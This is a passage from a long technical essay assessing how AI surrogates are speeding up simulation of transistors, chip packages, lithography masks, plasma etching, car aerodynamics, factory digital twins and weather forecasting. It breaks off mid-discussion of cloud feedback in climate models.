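The diode also shows how a surrogate fails outside its training range. The median error in the current was 1.9% within the range of voltages used in training, 25% just past it, and 74% above the diode's built-in voltage. Above that voltage, the silicon's resistance starts to limit the current, so the true curve flattens. The network had no training examples of this flattening, and its prediction kept growing exponentially.

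Kulkarni did better at telling users how much to trust a prediction. The paper uses conformal prediction to set 90% error bars, giving more weight to diodes in a similar physical regime. The method gives no error bar when it has too few similar diodes. With the required accuracy for current set at 5%, it accepted 80% of the cases with a measurable current, and 96% of those met the requirement. Disagreement between six separately trained networks was a much worse guide, as the range of their predictions covered only 47% to 73% of the errors, depending on the quantity. Kulkarni tested the error bars only at voltages well below the built-in voltage, and measured errors against a TCAD program rather than real diodes.

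A neural network can save more time when simulating larger devices. *Mesh-Native Physics-Informed Graph Surrogates for TCAD-in-the-Loop Design Space Exploration* (Popryho, Sadeghi and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) uses one to simulate gallium nitride power transistors with several parallel fins. Sentaurus, a widely used commercial TCAD program, took about 19 minutes for a device with two fins and over 7.5 hours for one with 38. The network took between 65 milliseconds and 1.7 seconds, making it 16,000 to 41,000 times faster.

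That comparison excludes the time needed to make the mesh, about 30 seconds per design. Popryho and colleagues say a typical full simulation takes 20 to 60 minutes, so a search that needs a new mesh for every candidate is only about 40 to 120 times faster with the surrogate. They also ran 313 designs through Sentaurus for training and validation, and used about 40 hours of GPU time to train five networks. On those figures, the surrogate would save computing time overall after roughly 350 to 430 designs, or later if compared with a solver coarsened to the same accuracy.

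Within the training range of one to five fins, the median error was 14% for the maximum current and 16% for the resistance when switched on. These errors are too large for a final design. But the predicted ranking of designs by maximum current was almost perfect after only about 25 training designs, so the predictions can still be used to shortlist designs.

Adding physics to the training helped most on unfamiliar devices. On familiar ones, a network trained only on data predicted the maximum current more accurately, with an error of 7%. On devices with six fins, its error was 53%, compared with 38% for a network penalized during training for creating or destroying current. On the only test design with eight fins, the error was about 300% for the data-only network and about 4% for the penalized one, though a single design is weak evidence. The data-only network also never produced a usable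 threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on, because its predicted fields didn't conserve current.

*PCGD* (2026) points out that most surrogates that work on TCAD meshes predict the final state directly, with few chances to correct it on the way. An engineer can work around this by having the TCAD program refine the surrogate's answer. For transistors, then, AI surrogates are already fast and good enough for choosing candidates. The evidence that they improve prediction is weaker, because neither Kulkarni nor Popryho and colleagues compared their surrogates with measured devices.

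### Heat and stress in packages

A package connects one or more chips to the circuit board and carries their heat away. The heat equation for the copper rod applies here too, in three dimensions and with the chips as heat sources. Stress is the other problem, because materials expand by different amounts when heated. A 10-millimetre strip of copper warmed by 80 °C grows by about 14 micrometres, while a silicon strip of the same length grows by about 2. Repeated heating and cooling can crack the joint between them.

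The equations are well known, but packages are centimetres across and contain wires and joints a few micrometres wide, so a mesh that captures all of them is enormous. Engineers usually model the fine wiring as an averaged material, which hides local hot spots.

Vinci4D, a Silicon Valley company, sells AI simulation for this job. Albertson (2026), in *Simulation gets faster with Vinci4D's physics-driven AI*, reports that the company believes its software runs up to 1,000 times faster than conventional tools, with higher accuracy. Engineers can supposedly get results one day after a design change instead of two weeks. If both figures are right, a 1,000-fold faster calculation shortens the wait about 14-fold, presumably because preparing the simulation takes up much of the two weeks. Automatic meshing, the subject of chief executive Hardik Kabaria's doctoral work, would then be about as valuable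 as the faster solver.

Hof (2026) reports in *Vinci4D's physics model transforms chip design* that the company trains its models on physics equations and not on customers' designs, which helps it commercially because chip makers don't like to share designs. Vinci4D also raised $250 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, so investors find the claims credible. But the 1,000-fold figure has no stated error or named competitor, and the description of the company's work with the chip maker AMD also comes from Kabaria. A comparison published by AMD, with measured temperatures, would be much better evidence.

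There is good reason to expect AI to work here. Steady heat flow is close to linear, so how far a prediction is from satisfying the heat equation limits how large its error can be. The main input the equation can't supply is how well heat crosses the joints between materials. This depends on how the factory bonded them, so someone has to measure it. Package simulation is probably the level where AI could eliminate the most prototypes by 2028, if the vendors' accuracy claims are correct.

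### Finding a mask that prints the right pattern

Fabs draw circuits on silicon by lithography. Light shines through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating called a resist, which hardens or dissolves where enough light reaches it. The features are often smaller than the wavelength of the light, so the image blurs. Corners come out round and narrow lines may not print.

As a simplified example, suppose that blurring gives each square in a row half of its own light wave and a quarter of each neighbour's. The resist responds to the wave's height squared and prints wherever the result is at least 0.3. A slit one square wide gives a height of 0.5 at its centre, which squared is 0.25, so nothing prints. Widening the slit by a fifth of a square on each side raises the height at the centre to 0.6, which squared is 0.36, while the result in the neighbouring squares is only about 0.12. The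 line then prints exactly one square wide, although the slit in the mask is 1.4 squares wide.

The full optical model adds up several such blurs:

$$I = \sum_k \alpha_k\,|h_k \otimes M|^2$$

Here M is the mask, each $h_k$ is a blurring pattern with weight $\alpha_k$, ⊗ means applying the blur, and I is the brightness on the wafer. Calculating the printed pattern from the mask is fairly quick. *Inverse lithography* instead searches for the mask whose printed pattern comes closest to the intended one. Changing one part of the mask alters the image around it, so an optimizer has to adjust the whole mask together and repeatedly recalculate the image. It can also get stuck on a mediocre mask.

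Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Large Scale Mask Optimization Via Convolutional Fourier Neural Operator*, trained a neural operator to produce the mask directly. They first trained it on several thousand masks from a conventional optimizer. The network then made its own mask for each training design. The researchers used the optical model to compare this mask with the optimizer's, kept the better one in the training set, and retrained the network. After five rounds, the network's masks had replaced 26.5% of the originals for metal wiring and 74% of those for vias, the vertical connections between layers.

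The table gives the average number of places where a printed edge was too far from its target, on ten new test patterns of each kind.

| Method | Metal wiring | Vias | Area processed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional optimizer (source of the training masks) | 139.6 | 165.2 | 0.01 µm² |
| Optimizer aided by reinforcement learning | 128.8 | 288.5 | 0.22 µm² |
| Neural operator | 45.6 | 2.7 | 138.9 µm² |

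Anandkumar, who co-wrote the paper, says in her essay that the network produced better masks six times faster, but the paper reports a 631-fold speed-up over the faster of the two rivals. At those rates, each layer of a one-square-centimetre chip would take the network about eight days and that rival more than 14 years.

A surrogate normally can't outdo the solver it learned from, but this one could because a fast, trusted optical model was available to score any mask, regardless of how it was made. However, the two optimizers accept only small tiles, so Yang and colleagues had to cut each test pattern into 25 overlapping pieces for them and join the results, which may have slowed the optimizers and made their masks worse. The network's printed patterns also varied 10% to 13% more in area than the conventional optimizer's when manufacturing conditions drifted. Both optimizers were academic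 programs, and the team evaluated every mask with the optical model, without printing a wafer.

Industry's figures are far more modest once they include cost. NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs, estimates that the masks for one chip can take 30 million or more processor-hours, or about four months in a data centre with 10,000 processors. The company said in 2024 that 350 of its GPU systems could replace 40,000 conventional ones. *NVIDIA and TSMC Bring AI Into Fabs*, NVIDIA's June 2026 announcement as reproduced by Design & Reuse, puts the gain for TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, at 20% to 50% in cost-effectiveness or turnaround time, for the same total cost of ownership. The higher price of the hardware apparently offsets most of the large speed-up. In October, NVIDIA and Siemens claimed a speed-up of up to 12 times for next-generation chips, according to the Korean reporter 이 (2026) in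 *엔비디아·지멘스, 차세대 AI 칩 노광 연산 최대 12배 가속*.

These are all vendors' figures, and much of the gain comes from running conventional calculations on GPUs. In 2024 NVIDIA credited generative AI with a further doubling of speed. In that workflow, AI generates a nearly perfect mask and conventional physics calculations produce the final one, so a mistake by the network slows the process but doesn't reach the wafer.

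AI can clearly speed up mask design and sometimes improve the masks, but that doesn't by itself make the simulation of printing better. The threshold of 0.3 in the row of squares stands in for all the chemistry of the resist, and engineers have to fit that part of the model to test wafers.

### Etching and deposition

After lithography, the fab removes material where the pattern is open (etching) or adds a new layer (deposition). Many etching steps use a plasma, a gas in which some molecules have lost electrons. An electric field drives the resulting ions into the wafer. When the plasma is made from gases containing carbon, hydrogen and fluorine, the fluorine carries silicon away as a gas, while the carbon can build up into a film that stops the etching. A good recipe etches silicon dioxide quickly but leaves the silicon nitride beside it almost untouched.

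No compact equation for the surface gives the rate, because the rate depends on which bonds break when a particular ion hits a particular jumble of atoms. Quantum mechanics covers this in principle, but Anandkumar notes that with current methods an exact solution for even about a hundred electrons would take longer than the age of the universe. Chemists use an approximation called density functional theory (DFT). Even DFT is limited to a few hundred atoms for a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second), according to *Etching-to-deposition transition in SiO2/Si3N4 using CHxFy ion-based plasma etching* (An, Oh and colleagues, 2025).

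A learned force field is a surrogate for DFT. It assumes that each atom contributes an energy that depends only on its surroundings, and a neural network learns that contribution:

$$E = \sum_i \varepsilon_\theta(\text{surroundings of atom } i), \qquad \mathbf{F}_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial \mathbf{x}_i}$$

The second formula gives the force on atom i at position $\mathbf{x}_i$. The program then uses Newton's law to move every atom forward in time by a small step, at most two millionths of a nanosecond in this case, and recalculates the forces. Since only atoms within about 0.6 nanometres count as an atom's surroundings, doubling the number of atoms doubles the work, whereas in standard DFT it can increase the work about eightfold.

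An and colleagues, at Seoul National University and the memory-chip maker SK hynix, built such force fields for etching silicon dioxide and silicon nitride. Ion impacts create arrangements of atoms that are hard to anticipate when building a training set, so they first trained the network on thousands of varied structures, including half-density mixtures in which atoms clump into rough surfaces. Three times, they then used the network to simulate impacts, calculated 2,000 snapshots from those simulations with DFT, and retrained it.

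The finished force field bombarded a slab measuring 3 × 3 × 6 nanometres with 4,500 ions, one after another. The number of silicon atoms removed per ion rose with the ion's energy much as it does in published experiments. The simulations also reproduced a switch from etching to film growth that experimenters had seen at intermediate energies. These matches are real evidence of prediction, since the network learned from quantum calculations and was not trained on the etching rates. But with one type of ion at 300 electronvolts, the simulation etched away more than 10 nanometres of oxide before the switch, considerably more than in the experiment. The simulations are accurate enough to explain a mechanism, but not to set the timing of a recipe that has to stop within a nanometre.

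A general-purpose force field, trained on many materials, would save the work of building one for each process. *A Lightweight Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potential via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports a serious fault in one called 7net-0. When two atoms come closer than about 0.08 nanometres, the energy it predicts suddenly falls below zero, although real atoms repel each other strongly at that distance. The model scored well on gentle impacts because they don't push atoms that close together, but the ions used in plasma etching have hundreds of electronvolts and do. An and colleagues avoided the fault by using a standard repulsion formula at short range and training the network only on what the formula didn't account for.

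### From a few thousand atoms to a wafer

The slab holds about 3,600 atoms. Etching a hole 100 nanometres wide and 5 micrometres deep, roughly the size of those in flash memory, removes about 2.6 billion atoms. Learned force fields can handle far more atoms than An and colleagues used, but time is the harder limit. In a dense plasma, perhaps 10¹⁶ ions strike each square centimetre every second. An area the size of the slab would then be hit about once a millisecond. That interval is hundreds of millions of times longer than the few picoseconds the program simulates after each impact.

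An and colleagues therefore do not simulate the time between impacts. They assume that loose reaction products have time to evaporate before the next impact, and delete them using a list of known molecules. This assumption is reasonable for an ion beam in a laboratory, but a plasma also exposes the surface to neutral reactive fragments, called radicals, which react between impacts. The simulations leave these out. The same approach is spreading to other steps. *Atomic-Scale Mechanisms of SiO2 Plasma-Enhanced Chemical Vapor Deposition Revealed by Molecular Dynamics* (2026) applies it to growing silicon dioxide from a plasma.

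To simulate a whole process step, engineers must chain several models. One predicts which ions and radicals the reactor delivers to each part of the wafer. Atomic simulations can supply the reaction rates for each kind of particle, and another program uses those rates to calculate how the walls of the hole move as it deepens. An error in the first model changes the inputs of all the others. The reactor also changes with use, because deposits build up on its walls and alter the gas. Engineers therefore recalibrate their models for each machine and recipe, and a model that works on one machine may be wrong for the one next to it.

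Faster quantum calculations would help with the reaction rates, but not with conditions inside a particular reactor on a given day. NVIDIA says its software makes TSMC's chemistry simulations for new materials 50 times faster on average. That speedup could also produce far more training data for force fields.

For that, fabs rely on measurements. According to NVIDIA's June announcement, TSMC feeds hundreds of thousands of process parameters, from thousands of steps, into machine-learning models that keep production steady. NVIDIA calls the reduction in variation significant but gives no number. Such models can be very useful without containing any physics, but they learn from what the fab has already done, so a new material or a much deeper hole falls outside their training data. TSMC is also exploring a virtual fab called FabTwin. Blackridge Research's *NVIDIA and TSMC Deploy AI Across Chip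 Fabrication Workflows* describes it as a way to try out tool layouts before installing anything. FabTwin simulates where machines go and how work moves between them, which is much easier than simulating the chemistry inside them.

The direct measure of replacement would be how many fewer test wafers a fab runs when it develops a process, but none of these companies' figures measures this. Recipes and yields are among a chip maker's most valuable secrets, so outside researchers have no equivalent of the decades of shared records that weather models learn from. An and colleagues checked their force field against published ion-beam experiments, even though some of them were SK hynix staff. Secrecy also makes the forecast hard to judge, because TSMC or SK hynix could combine atomic simulations with years of private wafer data and cut its test wafers sharply by 2028, and outsiders might not find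 out until well afterwards.

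## Simulating products and factories

Manufacturers simulate two different things. One is the physics of a product or of the process that makes it, such as air flowing round a car, a bumper crumpling in a crash, metal shrinking in a mould or a weld pulling a frame out of shape. The equations are largely known, but solving them takes a lot of computing. The other is the flow of work through a plant, including its machines, queues, breakdowns and people. Plant simulations already run fast, but there is no equation for how long a worker takes to clear a jam.

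### Choosing among thousands of designs

Engineers typically run a few hundred conventional simulations of varied designs and train a surrogate on the results. They use the surrogate to score thousands of new designs, run conventional simulations of the best few, and build a prototype of the best one.

The Chinese carmaker BYD has published results for its own production cars. In *HGPTrans*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a network trained on a public collection of about 8,000 simulated cars and fine-tuned it on part of a set of 400 BYD designs. The network takes 0.3 seconds per design, compared with tens of hours for a conventional simulation, so it could score 10,000 designs in under an hour.

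On designs held back from training, the predicted drag was off by an average of 1.6% for sedans and 2.1% for SUVs. Car engineers measure drag in counts, which *DrivAerStar* (2025) defines as steps of 0.001 in the drag coefficient. The average errors were 3.2 counts for sedans and 5.3 for SUVs, and the worst was 18. *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) points out that most studies of such surrogates report only overall accuracy, not how reliable the prediction is for a particular car.

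Designers often care more about which of two designs is better than about the exact figure. BYD's network correctly ranked 87% of pairs of sedans and 88% of pairs of SUVs. But the data covered five different models of each kind, so many of those pairs were probably quite different cars, and late in a project engineers compare small changes to one body. *Benchmarking Convolutional Neural Network and Graph Neural Network based Surrogate Models* (2025) used data closer to that task: 343 shapes derived from 32 starting designs in five real car projects. Its two networks correctly predicted whether a change raised or lowered drag about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

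General Motors designers can get a drag estimate within minutes from an in-house neural network, according to *AI Models Trained on Physics Are Changing Engineering* (IEEE Spectrum, April 2026). Small errors matter little at that stage. GM still tests a physical model of the car in a wind tunnel before launch, because the result feeds into the official fuel-economy figure. Tim Costa of NVIDIA told Manufacturing Magazine (2026) that an AI method is useless to a manufacturer if it is ten times faster but 1% off. That standard seems right for final decisions about a car but too strict for early design work.

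For variants of known cars, surrogates already approximate the solver quickly and accurately enough for early design. They haven't been shown to replace experiments, because BYD tested its network against conventional simulations, and most of what the network saves is simulation runs. Liu and colleagues still recommend running a full simulation before freezing a design. Searching more designs may well lead to fewer failed prototypes, but they give no figure for that.

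### Stress, vibration and small training sets

A drag prediction can be accurate even when the local forces are somewhat wrong, because drag sums forces over the whole body and local errors partly cancel. But a part usually breaks at one point, so predicting whether it will break requires accurate local values.

Lee, Jeong and Kang (2026), in *PhysicsBench*, compared 66 AI models on a range of engineering tasks. For the prediction tasks they trained each model on only 20 to 200 examples, since few design projects can afford more. One of their scores is

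$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum (y-\hat y)^2}{\sum (y-\bar y)^2}$$

where y is the simulated value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

| Quantity | Best R² with 200 training examples |
|---|---|
| How far each point of a loaded bracket moves | 0.93–0.98 |
| Stress in the same bracket | 0.76–0.83 |
| Airflow over and around a car | 0.955 |
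| Frequencies at which a wheel vibrates | 0.89 |
| Shapes in which the bracket vibrates | below 0 |

Stress is harder to predict than movement because it depends on how sharply the movement changes from point to point, and calculating that change magnifies small errors, as it did for Kulkarni's diodes. The bracket errors were also concentrated around the bolt holes, where cracks are likely to start.

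The result for vibration shapes may be partly an artefact of the metric. A vibrating part moves back and forth, so a shape and the same shape with its sign flipped describe the same motion, but a prediction with the flipped sign gets a very low R². Lee and colleagues simply treat vibration shapes as a task that no model learned.

On one test car, the error in surface pressure fell from 11% with 20 training cars to 4% with 200. Huang and Stuart's network had an error of 12% after training on 4,000 cars. The newer network may have done better partly because all the cars in its dataset are variations on one basic shape.

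Very small training sets can also defeat large networks. With 20 wheels to learn from, a network with 12 million parameters predicted the same mass for every wheel, while a version with 0.8 million did much better. The best model changed with the amount of data in six of the seven kinds of task, so a manufacturer can't just pick the winner of a large public benchmark. (Narnia Labs, the company that hosts the rankings, left its own models out of them.)

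### PhysicsX and the shortage of data

PhysicsX, a London company founded by two former Formula 1 engineers, sells models pre-trained on many simulations. Dina (2026) reports in *PhysicsX raises $300M at $2.4bn for AI physics simulation* that the company more than doubled its valuation in under a year and is growing fastest in hardware for AI data centres. Its investors include Siemens and the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials.

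For cars, PhysicsX makes its own training data. *PhysicsX reels in $300M to speed up hardware design with AI* (Deutscher, 2026) describes software that automatically varies 260 starting designs chosen by the staff. The company has run more than 20,000 simulations this way, and PhysicsX's *Scaling Physics AI for Automotive Aerodynamics, Part II* claims that pre-trained models then need far less data for a new use. BYD's results support the principle, though the gain was modest. Pre-training on the public cars cut the average error from 2.3% to 1.9%.

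Customers still need their own simulations to check and adapt such a model. In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (2026), one network's drag error rose nearly 60-fold when researchers trained it on one public dataset of cars and tested it on another without adapting it. Part of such a gap can come from differences in how the cars were simulated, rather than from the cars themselves. PhysicsX explains in *Scaling Physics AI for Automotive Aerodynamics* that the choice of solver, turbulence model and mesh affects the computed flow.

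The chief executive, Jacomo Corbo, told IEEE Spectrum that the models run 10,000 to nearly a million times faster than simulation. Like most published speed-ups, this excludes the time needed to generate data and train the models. The company also says it tripled its booked revenue in a year. That is decent evidence that engineers find the tools useful, but it shows little about how many physical tests they skip.

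### Correcting a process while it runs

In metal 3D printing, a laser often melts a small pool of metal that moves along the part. If the pool is too shallow, the layers don't fuse properly, and if it is too deep, gas can stay trapped in the metal. In their November 2026 review of digital twins, Chen and colleagues describe a controller that uses a network to predict low, middle and high values for the pool's depth over the next several steps. The controller looks for settings for those steps that keep the whole range within limits, applies the first, measures the result and starts again.

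This requires much less of a simulator than designing the part does. The network only has to predict the near future accurately, and each measurement corrects it before errors build up. A controller like this could reduce scrap even if it isn't accurate enough to replace inspecting the part.

### Simulating the flow of work

Planners usually model a plant with discrete-event simulation. The program keeps a list of upcoming events and jumps from one to the next, skipping the time between them. Suppose a machine takes 8 minutes per part, and parts arrive at 9:00 and 9:05. At 9:00 the machine starts on the first part, and the program adds a finish at 9:08 to its list. At 9:05 the second part joins the queue. At 9:08 the first part leaves, the second one starts, and the program adds a finish at 9:16. For a whole plant, the program draws processing times and breakdowns at random from distributions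 fitted to the plant's records, and repeats the run many times to find the spread of outcomes.

Queues make the results very sensitive to those records. If arrivals and processing times both vary at random (with exponential distributions), the average wait in the queue is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,s$$

where s is the average processing time and ρ is the fraction of the time the machine is busy. With a part arriving every 10 minutes on average and 8 minutes of processing, the machine is busy 80% of the time and parts wait 32 minutes. If processing really takes 9 minutes, they wait 81. An error of one minute in the input makes the true wait two and a half times the predicted one.

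Computing time is rarely the obstacle to simulating a factory. *Digital Twin-based Smart Manufacturing* (2025) describes a system that automatically generates simulations of a production line from its layout and runs them about 400 times faster than real time, so an eight-hour shift takes 72 seconds. When a machine fails, the system works out how to share its jobs among the other machines. Because the simulations already run this fast, a neural surrogate would add little. AI agents could help more by building the model and keeping it current, which is the slow part.

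The published checks on accuracy are encouraging but fairly easy to pass. *LineFlow* (2025) presents a production-line simulator whose developers used public records to model part of a real line. The simulated number of finished parts closely matched the real number, but the developers took the processing times from the same records, averaged over 100 parts at a time, and those times largely determine the output. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) describes a digital twin of a car-parts plant that its developers check against daily performance figures, and a separate twin that researchers tested on a laboratory set-up with two workers and two conveyors.

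A harder test would be to predict a production line's output before a change, then compare the prediction with the actual output afterwards. This test is also the relevant one for whether simulation can replace experiments. Long before the current wave of AI, planners were already comparing factory layouts on computers rather than building several to see which worked best. The experiments left to replace are mostly pilot runs and the months of adjustment after a line opens.

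### Keeping a twin in step with its plant

A twin has to estimate quantities that no sensor measures well. A standard method, the Kalman filter, blends the twin's prediction with the sensor's reading z according to how reliable each is:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{predicted}} + K\,(z-x_{\text{predicted}}), \qquad K=\frac{P}{P+R}$$

P is the variance of the prediction's error, and R is the variance of the reading's error. Suppose the twin predicts that a cutting tool has worn by 0.20 mm, with a typical error of 0.02 mm, and a sensor reads 0.25 mm, with a typical error of 0.04 mm. Then K is 0.2, and the new estimate is 0.21 mm. If there is no wear sensor, a network can estimate the wear from other signals, such as vibration and cutting force. Engineers call this soft sensing.

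*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) compares a digital twin of the cooling plant at the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee with a full year of data. Across 47,186 readings, the twin's predictions for the temperature of the returning coolant were 0.5 to 0.9 °C too high on average. The paper attributes this bias to a 6% difference between its figure for the coolant's heat capacity and the one built into the data. This suggests that the recorded heat loads had themselves been calculated from the temperatures. If so, the twin's inputs were partly derived from the temperatures it was predicting, and the small error is weaker evidence of its accuracy.

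Plants also change as tools wear, sensors degrade and new batches of steel turn out slightly harder than the last, so a model that was accurate in January can be wrong by June. Engineers can watch for growing prediction errors, but Chen and colleagues note that these may appear only after the plant has changed. A running plant also supplies data only for the conditions it is operating in. Updating the model can make its predictions worse, and few studies check the updated model before putting it into use. One remedy is for engineers to keep the old model running while they train a copy on the new data, and to switch only when the copy has passed a test on later readings.

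The error bars on a twin's predictions are also often unreliable. Comparing several trained networks, for example, mainly measures uncertainty in the model, not variation in the plant itself, and the width of the error bars depends on choices such as the network's design. Chen and colleagues also warn that checking each part of a twin separately doesn't guarantee that the whole works, because an error in estimating the tool's wear carries into the prediction and then into the choice of settings.

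Savings are hard to measure. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier review in which fewer than 10% of digital-twin studies demonstrated any feedback from the simulator to the real system. In the rest, any saving would depend on what people did with the predictions.

### Missing records, rare faults and people

Costa says the AI model is rarely what holds manufacturers back. Many keep design, production and maintenance data in systems that don't connect, and have no single digital description of their plant. This is tedious to fix, but with money and AI agents, manufacturers could probably fix much of it by 2028.

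Breakdowns are harder to simulate because even complete records contain few of them. If a machine has failed twice in two years, its true rate could plausibly be anything from one failure in eight years to three or four a year. In PhysicsBench, models trained on 20 engines run to failure predicted the remaining life of other engines no better than guessing the average. Training on more engines helped, but few factories will let even 20 expensive machines run until they break.

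A plant simulation often represents a worker as a random processing time fitted to past shifts. Real workers may hurry when a queue builds up, help a neighbour or skip a required step, and they may change these habits when the layout or bonus scheme changes. The fitted times can then stop applying to the change the planner wants to test. A digital twin is therefore most useful for small adjustments to a line that has run for a while, and a manager planning a very different line still needs a pilot run.

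## Simulating weather and climate

Unlike the planner of a new production line, weather forecasters have decades of complete records and can test every forecast within days. AI weather models now beat the best conventional forecasts on most measures. Climate models simulate the same atmosphere, but they have to predict the statistics of a world warmer than any in those records, and nobody can check a projection for 2080 until then.

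### Why weather suited AI

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a record of the global atmosphere since 1940. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made it by running one version of its weather model over past decades and continually correcting it with old observations. ERA5 is far more consistent than the raw observations, has no gaps, and gives the state of the atmosphere every hour at points about 25 km apart. FourCastNet 3, one of the leading models, learned from 37 years of this data, or about 324,000 snapshots, each with a million points per variable.

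Weather forecasting also benefits from a short horizon. A 15-day forecast takes 60 six-hour steps, compared with about 146,000 for a simulated century, so errors have little time to build up. The weather two weeks from now will usually resemble weather in the historical record.

ERA5 has faults that a network can copy, much as Patel's networks copied their solvers. For example, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues note in *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) that observations constrain its rainfall poorly. An AI forecast also needs a starting state, which weather services still mostly get by combining new observations with a conventional model. So far AI has mainly replaced the forecasting step, and satellites, balloons and weather stations are as necessary as before.

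### How two AI models make a forecast

Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *FourCastNet 3*, describe a neural operator adapted to a sphere. One step goes like this:

1. The network takes the current winds, temperatures, humidity and other variables on a 721 × 1,440 grid, along with the angle of the sun.
2. The program adds a random pattern that varies smoothly over the globe.
3. The network compresses everything onto a grid half as fine in each direction.
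4. Eight blocks process the result. Most of them combine each place with its surroundings, and the others work on waves that span the whole planet.
5. The network expands the result back to the full grid, which gives the weather six hours later and the input for the next step.

A different random pattern gives a different forecast. Fifty of them make an *ensemble*, and if it rains in Hamburg in 40 of the 50, the chance of rain is 80%. To train the network to produce sensible ensembles, Bonev and colleagues mainly used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

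$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i |x_i - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{i,j}|x_i - x_j|$$

Here the $x_i$ are the m forecasts, y is what happened, and a lower score is better. If three forecasts are 18, 20 and 22 °C and the true temperature is 21 °C, the score is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78. Three identical forecasts of 20 °C would score 1. The second term rewards disagreement between forecasts when the outcome is uncertain, which discourages blurred predictions. But the score treats each place separately, so an ensemble of physically impossible maps could still score well. The developers therefore added a term that compares the waves in the forecast with those in the real weather.

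GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model. It starts from noise and, guided by the recent weather, removes the noise bit by bit to produce a plausible state 12 hours ahead. This works very well but takes longer, because the network has to run many times for each 12-hour step.

The standard to beat is IFS-ENS, ECMWF's conventional ensemble. In its developers' 2024 evaluation, GenCast scored better than IFS-ENS on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Bonev and colleagues tested FourCastNet 3 on forecasts started every 12 hours through 2020, a year outside its training data, and found that it beat IFS-ENS by nearly the same margin as GenCast did. The spread of FourCastNet 3's ensembles roughly matched the size of their errors, so a user can tell roughly how far to trust a forecast. Few of the engineering surrogates in earlier sections could provide such a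 measure of uncertainty.

FourCastNet 3 produces a 15-day forecast in a minute on one GPU. GenCast takes 8 minutes on a comparable chip, and ECMWF's model takes about an hour on 96 processors, though on a much finer 9 km grid. Training FourCastNet 3 took roughly 90,000 GPU-hours. If one GPU-hour counts as ten processor-hours, the computing saved over ECMWF's model equals the computing used in training after about 9,400 forecasts. A weather service that runs 50 forecasts twice a day would run that many in about three months. This comparison is fairer than most published speed-ups because FourCastNet 3 is more accurate than ECMWF's model, so there is no reason to coarsen that model's grid to match FourCastNet 3's accuracy.

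Conventional models are still improving, partly by borrowing from AI. *2026年度戈登·贝尔气候建模奖发布，中国企业首次入围* (赵, 2026) reports that a Chinese model called SD3 predicts large-scale pressure patterns usefully for 10 days, longer than ECMWF's model or its American counterpart. For daily forecasts, though, SD3's developers blend conventional runs with AI forecasts and pull the detailed simulation towards the blend (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *SD3*), so AI may deserve some of the credit.

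### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the records contain no example. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues created artificial gray swans by removing every cyclone of category 3 or above from the training data of an earlier version of FourCastNet. The retrained network could not accurately forecast category 5 storms, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. Its ordinary forecasts were as good as before, and the usual global scores did not reveal the problem.

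They also deleted the strong storms in a single ocean basin from the training data. That network kept some skill in the basin, apparently because its training data still included strong storms elsewhere. The same group later studied the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024, which was about twice the region's previous maximum in the training data. The AI model GraphCast forecast it eight days ahead. The researchers attribute this to "translocation", meaning that the network had learned from similar storms in other regions. Events that are new to one region are therefore much less of a problem for these models than events that are new everywhere.

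Later evidence is mixed. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *Science Advances* that physics-based models still predict record-breaking extremes better than AI models do. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Huawei's Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than conventional models overall, but did worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly.

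*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports the most favorable results for AI, from tests of GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and the newer FGN on 178 tropical cyclones. The AI models set up for operational use beat IFS-ENS by a larger margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. However, the range of storm strengths they produced stayed close to ERA5's, even after further training on sharper data, and a 25 km grid smooths out a cyclone's strongest winds. Their training data also included many strong storms, so their success doesn't overturn the gray swan result.

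AI can help study gray swans without extrapolating to them on its own. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) pairs an AI emulator with a conventional climate model. In this kind of sampling, the program repeatedly restarts the runs that seem to be heading for an extreme. The conventional model's computing time therefore goes to those runs, and its equations produce the extreme itself.

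*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) instead searched for small changes to a real storm's starting state. These changes turned Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which had gone north over the Atlantic, into a storm that struck the US East Coast as Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Emergency planners could use such scenarios, but nobody has observed a storm like this one, so there are no measurements to check its simulated strength against.

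### Why climate is a different problem

Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast a particular storm, though the limit is in dispute. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) asks whether it is a strength or a flaw that accurate AI models miss the "butterfly effect", the growth of tiny disturbances into large ones. Models that miss it may make the weather look more predictable than it is. For climate, chaos is mostly noise, which modellers can average out over many runs.

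Averaging does nothing for an error that all the runs share, and the most important such error comes from clouds. In round numbers, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps an extra 3.9 watts per square metre. The planet then warms until it loses that much more heat to space. If clouds didn't change, each degree of warming would release about 1.6 watts more. But warming may thin out the low clouds that reflect sunlight, which would add back c watts per degree, so the eventual warming is

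$$\Delta T = \frac{3.9}{1.6 - c}$$

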